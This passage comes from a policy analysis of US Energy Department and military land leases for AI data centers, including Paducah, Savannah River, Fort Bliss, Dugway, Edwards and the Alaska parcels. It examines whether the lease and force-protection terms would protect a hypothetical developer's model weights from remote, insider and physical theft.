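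Savannah River has moved more slowly. The original deadline for proposals was 5 December 2025, but the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), posted later that month, gave it as 9 January 2026. Salem's *RFP for Savannah River data centers closed, proposals being assessed* (2026) reported at the end of January that officials were assessing the bids. On 20 July, NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a one-gigawatt data center (NNSA, 2026). Amentum would also build about two gigawatts of generation, starting with natural gas and later moving to nuclear power.

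NNSA stressed that the choice was not a final lease award. Any agreement would depend on permits, "safety and security evaluations" and other approvals. The evaluations could include how Amentum's customers will protect their models, but at a nuclear weapons site, officials probably meant the safety and security of the site itself. A phased lease could give NNSA leverage if, for instance, Amentum had to pass a security review before receiving the next piece of land. NNSA hasn't said whether the phases will work that way.

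The department announced on 29 July 2026 that it had selected the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data center at Paducah. NextEra Energy would build and own the power plant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. According to the Associated Press article *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026), Brookfield was still talking to potential users, so the site might be used to train frontier models, to run them, or for much less sensitive work.

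That uncertainty makes the buildings harder to design, because a developer without a tenant may be reluctant to pay in advance for shielded halls and separate networks. Brookfield's spokesperson estimated that 70% of the project's $100 billion would go on equipment such as servers, routers and chips, so checking suppliers and deliveries would also be a large task.

Paducah will also have more people working near the data center than is usual at a former industrial site. The department expects the cleanup to last until 2065, so contractors will be demolishing buildings and removing old equipment for decades while the data center runs. Most of these workers will have good reasons to be nearby. Their gates and badges will control access to the cleanup area, but Brookfield will need its own way to keep them out of the machine halls.

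The law on leasing at Paducah might occasionally let the department raise its security demands. Perkins Coie notes that section 7256, which limits a lease's first term to ten years, applies there alongside the Atomic Energy Act. If the department used that section for a lease signed in late 2026, the first term would end about five years after the expected completion date. Officials could then ask for better protection as a condition of renewal, unless the lease already gave Brookfield the right to renew on the same terms.

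Less is clear about Idaho and Oak Ridge. Holland & Knight (2025) gave 19 December 2025 as the expected date for announcing selections in Idaho. At Oak Ridge, the department wanted to finish negotiations within 90 days of the deadline for proposals, or by 1 March 2026. Under the terms of the request, negotiations would then end automatically unless the department extended them in writing. These were only planned dates, so they don't establish whether the department chose anyone or signed a lease. The Associated Press mentioned neither site when it described the projects at Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River in August 2026, but its article was mainly about Paducah and may simply have left them out.

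## Security terms and progress on military land

The Air Force and the Army have offered companies land at 19 installations since October 2025, and the Army has chosen developers to negotiate for two of them. No signed lease is publicly known. The Army requires bidders to submit a security plan, much as the Energy Department does at Oak Ridge, but none of the known terms mention model weights. The January order would also have had the Secretary of Defense write hardware regulations for sites like these, and no public rule has replaced them.

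### The leasing power and force protection

Both services rely on section 2667 for what they call an "enhanced use lease." Under such a lease, a company builds at its own expense on land the service wants to keep, and pays at least fair market value, in cash or in kind.

The rent rule allows strong security terms. An appraiser values the lease on its actual terms, and expensive duties lower that value. The Army could therefore presumably accept a lower rent from Alder in return for better protection of its models. But officials would have to want that, and the Army's stated objective is to "maximize the financial return".

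In the July order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump told the Secretary of Defense to lease land competitively "as and when" the secretary considers it necessary or desirable. The only security condition on these leases is the order's phrase about security and force protection, and force protection is about guarding the base and its people.

An officer responsible for force protection at Fort Bliss would ask whether a truck bound for Alder's building might carry a bomb, or whether a technician on the roof could photograph a training exercise. She would have no particular reason to ask how many engineers can copy Alder's weights, because stealing the weights would not make the base or anyone on it less safe.

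The early public debate also concerned protecting the base from its tenants. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned in Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) that letting many people onto a base creates opportunities for espionage and sabotage. An Air Force spokesperson replied that the service would take proper precautions "to protect the installation and its assets". Those assets would not include Alder's model weights, which would belong to Alder.

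### The Air Force's offers

The first offer was the Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), published on 15 October. It covered more than 3,000 acres on five bases, about two-thirds of them at Edwards in California. Each project had to add more than 100 megawatts of demand and cost at least $500 million.

Defense One reported that bidders also had to show they had built three AI data centers, drawing at least 100 megawatts of new power, within the past three years. Few AI developers could meet that requirement, since many rent their computing. Alder would probably have come to Edwards as a data center company's customer and, like Birch, would have had no direct security obligations to the government.

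The Air Force didn't reserve any computing for itself. It may buy services from the data centers but doesn't have to, and it expects them to serve mainly commercial customers. It was more interested in electricity. If a developer builds a power source for the data center, the base gets first refusal on the power during a grid outage.

Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* promotes the security benefits of "military-patrolled federal property". According to the same page, the Air Force will try to "move the fence" so that workers can reach the data center without passing through base security. The data center's staff will have to meet the base's security requirements only where that isn't feasible. Moving the fence makes sense for force protection because it keeps thousands of construction workers off the base, but it also removes much of the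 protection the tenant might have expected.

The Air Force had planned to choose winners by January 2026, but the process took longer. The companies in the running for the Arnold base in Tennessee had until 29 May to submit proposals but declined to do so, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*.

In April 2026 the service offered another 4,700 acres in Alaska, divided into 12 parcels on three installations, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* reported. It later moved the deadline from 29 May to 29 June. A procurement website's automated summaries of the Department of the Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2026) give some idea of the terms:

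- Lessees must comply with "security standards" and "national security provisions", which the summaries don't identify.
- The Air Force can terminate the lease, although lenders get some protection.
- Rent must be in cash, so a lessee could not pay part of it by guarding federal property.
- Companies may not use drones to survey the land.
- The Air Force has no current plan to run its own work in the data centers.

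The drone ban is a typical force-protection rule. The unnamed security standards could be more useful to Alder, but they might equally be the rules that apply to any contractor on a base. The four main selection factors are the project description, the financial return, the bidder's capability, and the project plan and schedule, and do not include security.

### The Army's security plan

The Army opened its competition on 15 December 2025 with a request titled *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (U.S. Army, 2025). It offered 50-year leases on land at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Bidding closed on 23 February 2026, after six amendments to the request.

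Bidders had to propose a plan to reduce cyber, physical, supply-chain and other security risks, according to DefenseScoop. The Energy Department used almost the same words for Oak Ridge, so the two departments probably worked from a common template. No cybersecurity standard for the plan is publicly known.

The Army was in a stronger position than the Energy Department to impose a single security standard. In an updated notice of January 2026, it attached a sample lease and warned bidders that the substantive terms were "not subject to further negotiation". Officials could have written a standard into that lease, and every bidder would have accepted it by submitting a proposal. But it isn't clear how firm the warning was, because the Army later gave the winners time to "finalize lease and other terms".

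Neither the Army's notice nor the Air Force's October notice mentions a limit on foreign ownership. The longer documents attached to them may contain one, and the Army's request had more than a dozen attachments. *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that on 26 March the Army conditionally selected Carlyle, an investment firm, for Fort Bliss and CyrusOne for Dugway. Funds managed by KKR and BlackRock jointly own CyrusOne. A limit could affect both companies because investors in such funds can include foreign governments. The January order would have required reports on the capital behind each project and let the secretary exclude an investor.

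### The Army's share of the computing

Unlike the Air Force, the Army expects to use the data centers. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in exchange for each lease, the Army will receive a dedicated portion of the computing power for AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems. Task & Purpose also describes the deal as land in exchange for computing.

This gives the Army its own reason to care about security at the sites, but strict rules for the machines that handle military data would not automatically cover a commercial customer's model weights.

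If the Army receives computing as rent, it may not legally be buying anything, so the AI security requirements that Congress ordered for defense procurement might not apply unless the lease includes them.

According to 李's *以土地换算力* ("trading land for computing power"), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times, the long-term aim is a campus that combines commercial computing, sensitive military data and on-site power. Such a campus would be more attractive to a foreign intelligence service than a commercial or military data center alone. It would also need strong separation between commercial and military users, because an attacker could rent computing as an ordinary customer and try to reach the military systems.

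### Progress by December 2026

In March, the Army expected the Fort Bliss project to begin operating in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and the Dugway project two years later. At that time, the companies still had to negotiate leases, and the Army Corps of Engineers still had environmental reviews to do. If the 2027 date still holds, the Fort Bliss designs must be well advanced, and new requirements for walls or separate networks would already be expensive.

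| Installation | Land on offer | Developer | Lease | Construction | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss | 1,384 acres | Carlyle, chosen to negotiate | Not signed in March; no later signing known | Start not confirmed | Commercial customers and the Army |
| Dugway | About 1,201 acres | CyrusOne, chosen to negotiate | Not signed in March; no later signing known | Start not confirmed | Commercial customers and the Army |
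| Fort Hood and Fort Bragg | About 207 acres at Fort Hood in the first round | None known; on offer again | None known | None known | Not established |
| Seven other Army bases | Not established | Proposals due 18 January 2027 | None | None | Not established |
| Edwards, Davis-Monthan, Robins and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst | 2,115, 300, 219 and 193 acres | Not established | None known | None known | Mainly commercial customers |
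| Arnold | 274 acres | None; no company made a proposal | None | None | None |
| Three Alaska installations | About 4,700 acres | Not established | None known | None known | Commercial customers |

Cook (2026) reported on 29 November, in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, that the Army's newest offer covers nine bases. The Army wants power plants on these bases, preferably with data centers beside them, and will reject proposals for a data center alone. The leases would last 25 years instead of 50, with a possible extension, so officials could reconsider the security terms sooner, though 25 years is still a very long time in AI. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg are on the list again, which suggests that the first competition produced no deal there, although the Army may have found more land.

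Neither service has described any of these projects as a frontier training site, and no frontier developer has publicly agreed to use one. The July order's definition of a data center project includes sites that only run finished models, so an Air Force lessee does not have to train models. The Army asked for "commercial data centers", which might not specialize in AI.

The reported budgets don't settle the question. The same Chinese article puts each of the Army's first two projects at about $2 billion. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $45,000 per chip, that would pay for about 44,000 Nvidia H100s, more than OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 but far fewer than a leading developer would want now. If the $2 billion covers only the buildings and power supply, and customers bring their own chips, the sites could be much larger. A smaller site could also hold a frontier model trained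 elsewhere, and its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

### What a base perimeter protects

A base perimeter offers almost no protection against remote intrusion. The guards at Fort Bliss, like the patrols near the Oak Ridge site, could not detect a hacker using a stolen login, so Alder would need the same network defenses there as in an office park.

The location could even make remote attacks slightly easier if the Army's use of the data center adds connections to it, as shared computing might at Oak Ridge. The Army could offset this risk by sharing intelligence about attackers or helping to monitor the network, but it could also give Alder that help on private land.

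The base perimeter helps a little against insiders, provided that the data center's staff have to pass through it. Base security might turn away a job applicant with a serious criminal record or a false identity but, like a commercial background check, would probably miss a foreign agent. Researchers who work remotely would not go through base security, and neither would on-site staff if the Air Force moves the fence to leave the data center outside it.

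A base could help most against physical entry. An intruder would have to get past armed guards, which RAND includes among its SL5 measures, before reaching Alder's own doors. A remote site such as Dugway might also offer a wide empty buffer, as is possible in Idaho, with the military controlling the surrounding land.

How much of this a tenant would get depends on where its building stands. The Edwards parcels lie along the inside edge of the base, where the fence is easiest to move and the buffer of controlled land is thinnest. A company there might have a private fence beside a military one. Gate guards look for weapons and explosives, not altered firmware, so a tampered server could arrive on an approved truck.

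Alder would need to know who responds when an alarm goes off at night. In Alaska, the Air Force plans to charge lessees for each emergency call, with fees to be negotiated, but "emergency services" may mean only fire engines and ambulances. If a lessee relied on the base for physical protection, its lease would have to state whether military police will come, how quickly, and whether they may enter a data hall where a customer keeps its model weights.
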